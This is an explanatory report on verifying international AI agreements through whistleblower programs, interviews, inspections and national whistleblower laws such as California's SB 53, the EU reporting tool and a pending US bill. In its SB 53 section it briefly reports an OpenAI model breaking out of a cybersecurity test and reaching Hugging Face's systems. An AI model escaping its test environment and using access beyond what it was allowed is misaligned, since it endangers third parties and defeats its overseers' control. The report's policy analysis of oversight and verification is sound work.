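# Whistleblowers, Interviews and Inspectors in Verifying AI Agreements

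## What has to be verified and which people would know

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to it. An agreement on AI might cap the size of training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model), require safety tests before a model's release, or forbid some military uses. A state that obeys such a rule while a rival secretly breaks it can end up worse off than if neither had signed, so states want to know before they sign how they would detect cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades.

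Equipment such as satellites, power meters and chip activity records can provide some of the evidence, but some can come only from people, such as an engineer who reports a violation or an inspector who walks through a building. No states have yet verified an AI agreement this way, so ideas about how to do it come from published proposals and comparisons with weapons treaties.

### A secret training run

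Take two states, A and B, which agree to declare every training run that uses more than 10^25 operations. (An operation is a single arithmetic step; Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, give roughly this figure for the most powerful systems of that year.) B then carries out a large run and does not mention it. Suppose B uses 10,000 chips, each of which manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (a round number for illustration), and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. The total is

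10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations,

which is more than three times the limit.

In the field's terms, B is the *prover*, the party that has to show that it complies, and A is the *verifier*, the party that checks. The agreement binds both states, so they swap roles when B checks A. A company can also be a prover, and an international body can be a verifier. B's *declaration* is what it tells A about its sites, chips, training runs and models. The run that B left out is *undeclared activity*.

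The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks A's job into four checks. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

1. **Declared models came about as claimed.** B might declare a run and lie about it, for instance by understating the amount of computation.
2. **Declared models have the properties that the rules require.** B might describe everything truthfully and still break a rule, say by training on prohibited biological data and hoping that A overlooks it.
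3. **Known data centers do nothing undeclared.** B might do its secret training on chips that A already knows about, and leave those hours out of the declaration.
4. **No hidden data centers exist.** B might use a site, or a scattered collection of chips, that A has never heard of.

If all four claims are true, B has not broken the rules at large scale. But B needs only one gap to cheat. Suppose A would catch a violation 90% of the time under each of the first three checks, but only 20% of the time when it searches for hidden data centers. If B is sensible, it will cheat by building a hidden data center, and A's chance of catching it will be about 20%. B could also commit a small violation under several checks at once, so that none looks large on its own. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the agreement's.

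### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

B can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. Similarly, B can give a believable account of how a known team spends its time, but A still wouldn't know whether another team exists elsewhere. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. As a result, even an innocent B may struggle to clear itself.

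Verifiers can check compliance in three ways. They can start from declarations, which contain a limited number of concrete claims to test. They can look separately for omissions and contradictions. They can also count something scarce, and in AI the obvious choice is chips. The more of the known computing power verifiers can account for, the less is left over for cheating.

The unexplained share can still be large. If B has 200,000 known chips and accounts for 95% of their use, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 10,000 chips, the number in the secret run above. The count will also be wrong if B makes chips in secret. However, Harack and colleagues note that money and skilled people tied up in known factories are not available for secret ones, which gives A at least a rough idea of how large secret production could be.

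A large data center draws power and gives off heat, so Wasil and colleagues think infrared imaging is a promising way to detect one. But they note that a state could evade it by putting the data center underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or placing the whole site inside a power plant. It is even harder to see what the chips are doing. Code and model files take up very little space, and Harack and colleagues say it is very difficult to tell reliably what kind of work a chip is doing, even with substantial data about hardware use and nobody trying to hide anything.

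The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, is somewhat more hopeful here. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification work notes that large training runs need fast connections between chips, and that a verifier with access to sample workloads could learn which patterns of power and network use are innocent. It also concedes that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against a determined cheat, who might spread one run across many smaller data centers.

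An engineer who worked on the run knows what the chips were doing because she set them to do it, so she doesn't need to infer the run's purpose from a power reading. This is the basic case for human sources, but the proposals differ on how much to rely on them. MIRI treats whistleblowers as a source of additional verification and mentions prearranged interviews only in a footnote. Baker and colleagues rely on people much more. Three of their six verification layers (sets of checks meant to give evidence independently of one another) depend on personnel, and a whistleblower program needs no new technology. Even so, they rate the program's effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are.

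### Who would know what

An *insider* is anyone whose job lets them see what the prover is doing, whether they work for the developer, a supplier or a government office. Wasil and colleagues mention employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers, and customs records and bank reports as further sources. The table below divides these groups by job and violation. Its entries are inferences from what each job handles, not findings from a staff survey.

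| Violation | Who would know | What they would have seen | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| False account of a declared model | Researchers and engineers on the run; staff who prepare training data; managers who approve the declaration | The real code, data and length of the run | What the declaration says (researchers and data staff) |
| Declared model that breaks a rule | Staff who test models; managers who decide on release; officials who receive test results | A failed test, prohibited data, or a release without the required approval | Whether the verifier already has the result |
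| Undeclared run in a known data center | The research team; operators who assign chips to jobs; finance staff who follow computing costs | Chips busy for months, or a very large cost under a vague label | The purpose of the run (operators and finance staff) |
| Hidden data center | Builders and site operators; chip and power suppliers; procurement staff, customs officers and banks; officials who approve the site; local residents | Construction, heavy power lines, chip shipments, payments through an unfamiliar company | What the chips compute, and whether the prover declared the site |

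The last column matters because a violation is a mismatch between what B did and what B told A, and most people will know only one of the two. An electrician who wires a hall for thousands of chips cannot tell whether the hall is on B's list, since such declarations would be confidential. A researcher may know everything about a run and assume that a manager declared it. B can make this worse through *compartmentalization*, dividing secret work so that each person knows only the part needed for the job.

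But A already has B's declaration, so a source can reveal a violation without recognizing it. For example, a source might report a large computing hall at a certain address, and A could then see that the declaration doesn't include it. This seems a good reason for a verifier to collect plain facts from many people, including those with modest jobs, and not just wait for a senior researcher who understands the whole project.

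OpenAI's report on GPT-4, Google's on the first Gemini models and Meta's on Llama 3, all from 2023 and 2024, each credit hundreds of contributors. These lists are a weak guide to how many people would know about a secret project. The companies were building commercial products and had no reason to keep their teams small, and many of the people they credit would have known little about the main training run. A state that wanted secrecy would involve fewer people, and Wasil and colleagues list a smaller organization as one way to evade whistleblowers.

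The number of potential witnesses may also fall for everyone. People currently produce or guide the production of the data, algorithms and hardware behind AI, but Harack and colleagues expect this work to become increasingly automated. Baker and colleagues doubt that human sources would reliably reveal small-scale use of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time), because so few people need to take part. People who know something may still not speak, since that depends on fear, loyalty and reward as well as on access.

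What these people know can reach A through several channels:

- In a volunteered report, an insider comes forward on her own initiative, perhaps through a *whistleblower program*, an agreed channel with protections and sometimes rewards.
- In an interview, the verifier chooses the person and asks the questions.
- In an inspection, the verifier's own staff visit a site and look for themselves.
- An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company for a sustained period, with access close to an employee's.
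- Outside contacts, such as suppliers and banks, pass on what they learn from doing business with the developer.
- Intelligence services recruit sources or intercept communications without the prover's agreement.

The channels differ in how much cooperation they need from B. Wasil and colleagues group whistleblowers with satellites because A can seek both kinds of evidence without B's permission, whereas inspections of data centers and developers require B to grant access. B may have a legitimate reason to refuse, since access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit (the *transparency-security trade-off*).

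### Which AI agreements exist

As of late November 2026, no agreement between states requires them to declare large training runs and lets other states check the declarations. Harack and colleagues judge that if states adopted rules on data center computing today, they could not verify them, but think five years of serious effort could change that.

The best-known recent agreement is between companies and a government. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. It is a single page and voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Each company promises four layers of control:

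- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

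The external auditor does something like a verifier's job, but reports to the board of the company under audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. None of the four layers gives the government a right to inspect or staff a way to report outside the company. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

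An earlier order, from June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring. This scheme comes closer to checking whether a declared model has the required properties, but it would not cover a model that a company didn't plan to release.

The main development between states is the US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that it would meet by November. Before Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times,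 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). An alert would resemble a declaration in that a state would be telling its rival something about its own AI. Bessent described no way for the rival to check an alert, or to learn of an incident that the other side keeps quiet.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments have also yet to settle which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. Monitoring would be difficult in any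 case. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to be verifiable only to a limited degree, even after five years of work. A satellite could not show whether an officer really made a decision or just approved what the software proposed, but the people in the room might know.

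## How a whistleblower program between states would work

The idea of using ordinary people to check a treaty comes from the disarmament debates of the 1950s. Lewis Bohn, an American arms control analyst, and Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, were among those who worked on "inspection by the people". Even if a state hid a forbidden weapons factory from foreign inspectors, it could hardly hide it from the workers. A treaty could therefore invite citizens of every country to tell an international body what they knew.

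The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, later made citizen reporting part of his plans for a world without nuclear weapons, calling it *societal verification*. Each state in the treaty would pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations. The right matters because giving state secrets to a foreign body is normally a crime, and sometimes treason. The duty may ease a conflict of loyalty, since a person who reports can say that she only did what her own country's law required. But a state that secretly breaks the treaty still runs the police and courts that should protect her.

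Mordechai Vanunu's case shows how much a source can risk. Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona, secretly photographed the inside of the plant before leaving in 1985. The following year he took his story to the *Sunday Times* in London, which had a nuclear physicist question him. In October 1986 the newspaper reported that Israel had probably built between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons. By then Vanunu had disappeared. An Israeli agent had persuaded him to fly to Rome, where the intelligence service Mossad drugged him and took him to Israel by ship. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 the government barred him from leaving the country.

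Vanunu's case is relevant to a whistleblower program between states, even though he was not reporting a treaty violation, since Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He had a fairly modest job but knew a great deal, and going abroad did not protect him. A program would need a way to get information out without exposing the source, and some protection for a source whose name comes out anyway.

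### One report from start to finish

Baker and colleagues focus on getting the information out. To see how their design would work, suppose B hid its secret training run in a data center that A already knew about. B declared that the chips spent those months answering customers' requests. An engineer who kept the run going knows that this is false and wants to tell A.

The engineer could try sending an encrypted message. TLS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. A VPN sends traffic through an intermediary to obscure its destination, and Tor sends it through several relays so that no single one knows both the sender and the destination. These tools protect a message while it crosses the internet, but B can read it before it is encrypted if B has a camera behind her desk or software on her laptop that records her keystrokes. B might also block or alter the message. Baker and colleagues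 think tools like Tor could still work for people whom B doesn't watch closely.

The proposal for the engineer is a building that A physically secures, perhaps an office near B's own. If only people with something to report went there, B could identify them by watching the door. The agreement would therefore require B to send relevant employees regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. Every visit would last equally long, so that its length wouldn't reveal who had reported something.

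A cannot see everyone. If 1,000 people each make four half-hour visits a year, the visits take 2,000 hours, about as much as one room can offer in a year of ordinary working days. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, each have around 100,000 employees, so each would need about 100 rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the visits mainly to the most relevant staff, so A will miss some people who know something.

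B could also cheat when it lists the relevant staff, by leaving out the team behind the secret run or sending impostors in their place. A can compare B's list with publications and social media, ask visitors questions that someone in their job should be able to answer, and check whether the size of each team looks normal. An impostor would also know about the deception and could report it.

Some of the groups whose help B would need are small. To defeat monitoring devices on its chips, for example, B would probably need specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 researchers in this field, counting graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware. A verifier might be able to identify most of the leading specialists and give each of them a chance to report. If AI systems take over some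 of the engineering work, Baker and colleagues say the systems could be required to refuse to help with violations and to report them. B could remove this behavior, but the people who removed it would know what B had done.

Once inside, the engineer needs to find out what B declared. B loads the parts that concern her work onto a personal computer, such as training code and a record of how B divided its computing power among projects. A representative of each side supervises her while she reads, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. B's representative makes sure nobody misuses the files, and A's makes sure she reviews them. A can't read the files, but it can take a *hash* of each one, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. By comparing hashes, A can tell whether B showed the engineer the same claims that it made elsewhere.

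The engineer sees that the declaration describes her training run as customer traffic. She then speaks to A's staff in private, within limits that A and B agreed on in advance. She may describe the violation in general terms and tell A what it would need in order to investigate further. For example, she could say that the chips in one hall ran a single training job from March to June, and that the scheduling records would confirm it. She may not hand over B's models, data or code, except through a technology that keeps them confidential.

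A and B would also agree on what A may ask. If A's staff pressed visitors for trade secrets, the visitors could tell B. This protects B but puts the engineer at risk. If B can ask its employees what A wanted to know, it can also ask what they answered, and she would have to lie convincingly to her employer.

A now has a specific claim to check against power readings and other records. But if it demands the records for that one hall the next morning, B may work out who talked, particularly if few people knew about the run. A would probably do better to wait and then ask for the records of several halls at once.

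### Reporting with a single yes or no

Even a short conversation can reveal more than B wants. Harack and colleagues therefore describe a "theoretical ideal" in which each visitor to a neutral building gives only one bit of information, a yes or a no. The program adds up the answers and reports the total to both A and B.

Suppose 200 of B's employees visit over three months, and each answers one question: "Do you know of any large training run that is missing from the declaration?" The program announces that three said yes. If B has no other information, each visitor has a 1.5% chance of having said yes, which seems like good protection.

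But B does have other information, because it knows who worked on the secret run. If only ten of the visitors knew about it, and all three yeses came from that group, each of the ten has a 30% chance of being a whistleblower. The size of the informed group matters much more than the number of visitors:

| Visitors who knew about the run | Chance that any one of them said yes, given three yeses |
|---|---|
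| 200 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 3 | 100% |

The totals must also cover large groups. If the program published a figure every day, and only one of the ten visited on Tuesday, a yes that day would reveal who gave it. Harack and colleagues suggest letting a large group of people use a digital system over many days and releasing anonymized results only at the end.

Because the answers are anonymous, A lacks almost everything it would need for an investigation. The three yeses might refer to the same run or to three different ones, and some may be mistakes. A cannot ask where the run took place, how the person knows about it, or whether she misread the declaration.

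Mistaken answers could hide real reports. Suppose B is innocent, but each visitor has a 1% chance of answering yes by accident or misunderstanding. Among 200 visitors, A should expect two false yeses and has about a 32% chance of getting three or more. To keep the risk of a false alarm to roughly 5%, A would have to ignore any total below five. If B is guilty and only ten visitors know, about half of them might have to answer yes before A took notice. In an ordinary interview, A could clear up many of these mistakes with a follow-up question.

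The yes-or-no design is also harder to use for people who know only some of the facts. An electrician who wired a large computing hall can't give its address with a yes or a no. He would have to check for himself whether the hall is missing from the list of declared sites, and B may not want to show that list to an electrician.

As a compromise, visitors could choose from a short list of violations, such as a false account of a declared model, prohibited training data, undeclared use of known chips, or a hidden data center. A would then know what kind of violation to look for. But each visitor would again be protected by a smaller crowd, because only a few employees might know about, for example, a hidden data center.

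B can also frighten people before they enter the building. It might claim that it can identify anyone who says yes, which could be true if its spies get into A's records. Or it might threaten to punish everyone who could have known. Since B also receives the total, it would know when to carry out that threat. A has little hope of proving that B made no such threats, because B could make them privately, to relatives as well as staff. If A monitored the employees' lives closely enough to check, it would learn many things B has good reason to protect, including where people in sensitive jobs live and work.

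For these reasons, and because B can choose loyal staff and keep secret work away from the visitors, Harack and colleagues don't expect whistleblower programs to work for militaries or secret government projects. This is a serious limitation, since other states would most want a source there. Harack and colleagues do think the programs can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies.

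### What a treaty could promise

If B identifies the engineer despite these precautions, she needs another kind of protection. A few countries' laws protect AI staff who report, but a treaty could extend protection to every member state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty. Its four lead authors all work at MIRI. The treaty would stop progress toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council. A separate technical body would coordinate verification.

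Article X of the draft covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information who reports in good faith. The information must be credible, but the violation need not have happened yet, since the article includes attempts and plans. It makes these promises:

- **No retaliation.** Member states must prevent dismissal, blacklisting, threats, prosecution, imprisonment and restrictions on movement, among other things. The ban also protects family members and close associates who help the whistleblower or are at risk because of the report.
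- **No silencing by contract.** Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot block a protected report.
- **Confidential channels.** The technical body and the member states run secure channels, with the option of anonymity. They may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary.
- **A way out.** Member states offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, as well as travel documents and help with secure transit.

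This comes close to Rotblat's legal right to report, though without his duty to do so. It also makes mistreating a whistleblower itself a treaty violation. The Executive Council could respond by demanding more monitoring, making the offending state give up AI hardware, or calling for sanctions. Scher and colleagues argue that existing nuclear safeguards encourage internal reporting but would not protect an informant from his or her own government. They also hope that some people on a secret project will be afraid of what they are building, and will speak up if doing so carries less personal risk.

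The protections look weakest when the accused is the United States or China, because the technical body has to pass all the compliance information it receives to both governments, unfiltered. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a secret Chinese training run. Article X would require the technical body both to guard her identity and to give her government the information she supplied. Even without her name, the details might be enough to identify her. A later draft could fix this by adding an exception for reports about the receiving state.

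Acting on her report could be difficult too. Inspecting a suspected site requires consensus in the Executive Council, so either founding member could block an inspection on its own territory. The other government would then have to rely on its own intelligence services or treat the refusal as suspicious.

Article X also doesn't set the kind of limits on reports that Baker and colleagues want. It requires the technical body to protect any commercial and state secrets it receives, but it doesn't list what a whistleblower may or may not bring. A government would probably be more willing to let its staff talk to foreigners if it knew that model files and code were off limits.

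In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that states could set up a whistleblower program in less than a year. They rate its feasibility as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdles. By comparison, they give a "Medium" rating and an estimate of two to five years to a proposed security device that would sit alongside AI chips and check what the chips do.

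The rating assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their estimates. They also estimate how quickly states could set up the program, not how often it would catch a violation. They imagine governments playing a major role in AI development and putting substantial resources into cheating, which is close to the situation in which Harack and colleagues expect whistleblower programs to fail. The two assessments are compatible because states could probably open the building and sign the protections within a year and still hear nothing from the staff of a secret military project.

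### Paying for reports

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to make people more willing to come forward, including training, changes in hiring, and public statements from political and industry leaders that whistleblowing is legitimate. They also suggest offering money, which has been tried before.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information helps bring in. According to Baker and colleagues, it awarded $600 million in 2023, which implies at least $2 billion in fines. A few large cases can dominate the total. For example, one person received about $279 million that year. Total awards fell to about $255 million in the 2024 fiscal year.

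These sums suggest that insiders can provide very valuable evidence, though they don't show how many would have spoken without a reward. The comparison with a treaty is also loose, because the SEC can compel a company to produce documents, fine it, and pay the whistleblower from the proceeds. A verifier cannot count on B to hand over documents or pay a fine. A might have to pay whistleblowers from its own budget, and B could then describe the program as a rival buying its secrets. Scher and colleagues leave payment out of Article X and mention it only as a possible change, warning that some may see it as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

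Rewards would also attract people who make things up, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only when A can confirm the allegation independently. That seems sensible, but the engineer must take the risk now for money that depends on what A can find later. If B blocks an inspection or moves the chips, she may get nothing even if she told the truth.

Payment also conflicts with anonymity. If a program collects only yes-or-no answers, the people running it can't tell whom to pay. Under Baker and colleagues' design, state A could know whom to pay, but an engineer who stays in state B cannot easily spend a large sum without drawing attention. State A might hold the money abroad until she leaves, but the reward would then be most useful to people already willing to emigrate.

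### Asylum, and the people left behind

Governments have often taken in people with sensitive knowledge. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 US law that let the Central Intelligence Agency bring in up to 100 defectors a year, along with their immediate families. A 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced fields.

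The 1951 Refugee Convention could provide a legal basis for protecting AI whistleblowers. It protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", but only once they are outside their own country. B could argue that prosecuting someone for stealing state secrets is not persecution. Scher and colleagues accept that states may need an amendment or a further agreement to clarify that AI whistleblowers qualify.

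Asylum worries the accused state for a different reason. An engineer who moves to A takes everything she knows with her, including secrets unrelated to the violation. Harack and colleagues warn that this could affect whether states agree to such a program. They suggest permanent sanctuary for the whistleblower and her family in a third country aligned with neither side. B would have less to fear from this, although A's intelligence officers could still try to visit her there.

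A third country may suit the engineer better too. If A and B are the United States and China, someone who reports one of them may not want to live in the other. But moving abroad would not be enough to keep her safe. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome after he had left Israel. The host country would have to protect her for years from a state with a strong motive to find her.

While the engineer stays in her job and B doesn't suspect her, she can come back on the next rotation and tell A what has changed. If she suddenly leaves the country, B will probably guess that she talked, and can start moving equipment and questioning her colleagues. So a verifier might prefer to reserve asylum for sources in danger, even though some people will refuse to speak unless they can leave first.

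Her family makes this harder. If the neutral building is abroad and she travels there alone, B has power over her husband and children while she decides what to say. If every visitor brings a family, the trips become expensive, and B would see each one as a chance for a valuable employee to defect. Even then, she would leave behind parents, siblings and friends. Article X forbids retaliation against relatives and close associates and requires states to help families travel. But B controls its own borders and has already broken the treaty once. A can give the engineer's parents visas and travel documents, but it can't force B to let them leave.

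## What the law now offers AI staff who report

Until states sign a treaty with protections like Article X's, AI staff have to rely on national law. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. But few laws limit what AI companies may build, so an employee who reports something very dangerous but legal may not be protected.

Contracts can also keep staff quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement promising never to criticize it. He refused, though this put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law offered him little protection.

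In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and said that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to set up anonymous channels and not to punish staff who go public after other channels fail. California and the EU have since given AI staff some legal protection, and the US Congress is considering more.

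### California's SB 53

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to *frontier developers*, defined as those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The secret run described earlier used about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, so that run alone would not bring a company under this law.

Any employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that violations of SB 53 include false public statements about catastrophic risks and failures to tell the state about serious incidents. A large developer also violates SB 53 if it ignores its own published safety framework. Of everything California staff can report, these violations are the most similar to a false declaration under a treaty.

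The law protects only some staff who report a danger that breaks no law. These "covered employees" are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could mean a large share of a company's staff or just a few members of its safety team, and a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models.

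The danger must also be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes its developer's or user's control.

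Sayidali and colleagues give a useful test case, in which an OpenAI model recently broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An employee who had foreseen this would have been warning of an autonomous cyberattack, which is on California's list. To be protected, she would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the attack could cause harm on that scale. LawAI points out that New York's law protects people who report a significant danger to even one person.

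The text of the law on FindLaw lets a covered employee report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported and show the reports to the company's directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report.

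The company may still work out who reported, especially if few people can use the channel, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying. Internal reports also create a problem for a verifier because they warn the people breaking the rules. *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites SEC figures showing that about 75% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the matter inside their companies.

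If the company punishes the employee, she can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. Shifting the burden of proof to the company matters because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

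A California judge can also issue a temporary order before the case ends, and must consider whether retaliation would frighten other staff. The state's own fine is weak, at up to $10,000 per violation, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes.

A report may achieve little even if the employee who makes it suffers no harm. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law.

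### The EU's reporting tool

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it and exchange messages with the Office anonymously. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It then has three months to report back, or six in exceptional cases.

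The tool had little legal backing at first. On August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover reports about the AI Act. The AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the act the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The directive bans retaliation and puts the burden on the employer to justify any punishment. It also frees people from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a violation. Unlike SB 53, it covers contractors and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. It also protects some people who go public, for instance when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. But member states must write these protections into their own laws, and they have done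 so unevenly. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu cites a 2024 Commission report that found weaknesses in several countries' measures against retaliation.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that the Office welcomes information about any activity that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. (AIWI advised the Office on the channel's policies.) The directive protects only reports about suspected violations of EU law. So the Office may carefully consider an employee's report of a frightening but legal experiment, but she may have no legal protection if she is fired for making it.

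The AI Act already requires something like a treaty declaration. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations of training. An engineer who knows her company skipped this step could report it as a violation. This protection is useful only for models that fall under EU rules, which don't cover AI used solely for military, defense or national security purposes.

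People outside the EU can also use the tool. AIWI says that a Californian employee would get confidentiality from the Office but not the EU's protection against retaliation, which requires an employment contract under EU law. She might qualify for SEC protection if her information shows that the company misled its shareholders. Cross-border reports are fairly common in finance. About 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States.

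### The federal bill in the United States

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and let them report three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
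- a security weakness that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

There is no 50-person threshold. Staff could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone with authority inside the company. A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation, including legal costs. No employment contract could take these rights away.

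In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but worry about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". A whistleblower might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response in its defense. They would delete the phrase, leaving a standard that US law has long applied to federal employees.

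They also want the remedies to mention equity. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and loses $2 million in unvested shares when her company fires her. After a year out of work, she could claim $600,000 in double back pay, but courts have not settled how to treat the shares. The bill also has no provision on visas, so a foreign engineer might fear losing the right to stay in the country along with her job.

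Small gaps in a law's wording can defeat many claims. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud. Many failed because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company.

The bill was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, whose final version Congress was still negotiating in November. A new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes, and supporters would then have to reintroduce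 any bill that hadn't passed.

### What reports have achieved so far

It is too early to judge the new channels by results. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized information about staff reports every year, but only from 2027. AIWI says the EU office has yet to prove that it can enforce the rules.

Individual cases offer limited encouragement. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, that Microsoft's Copilot Designer image generator was producing violent images. Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes, according to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025). California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on November 16, 2026, but the account in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline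 Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) doesn't mention a report from staff.

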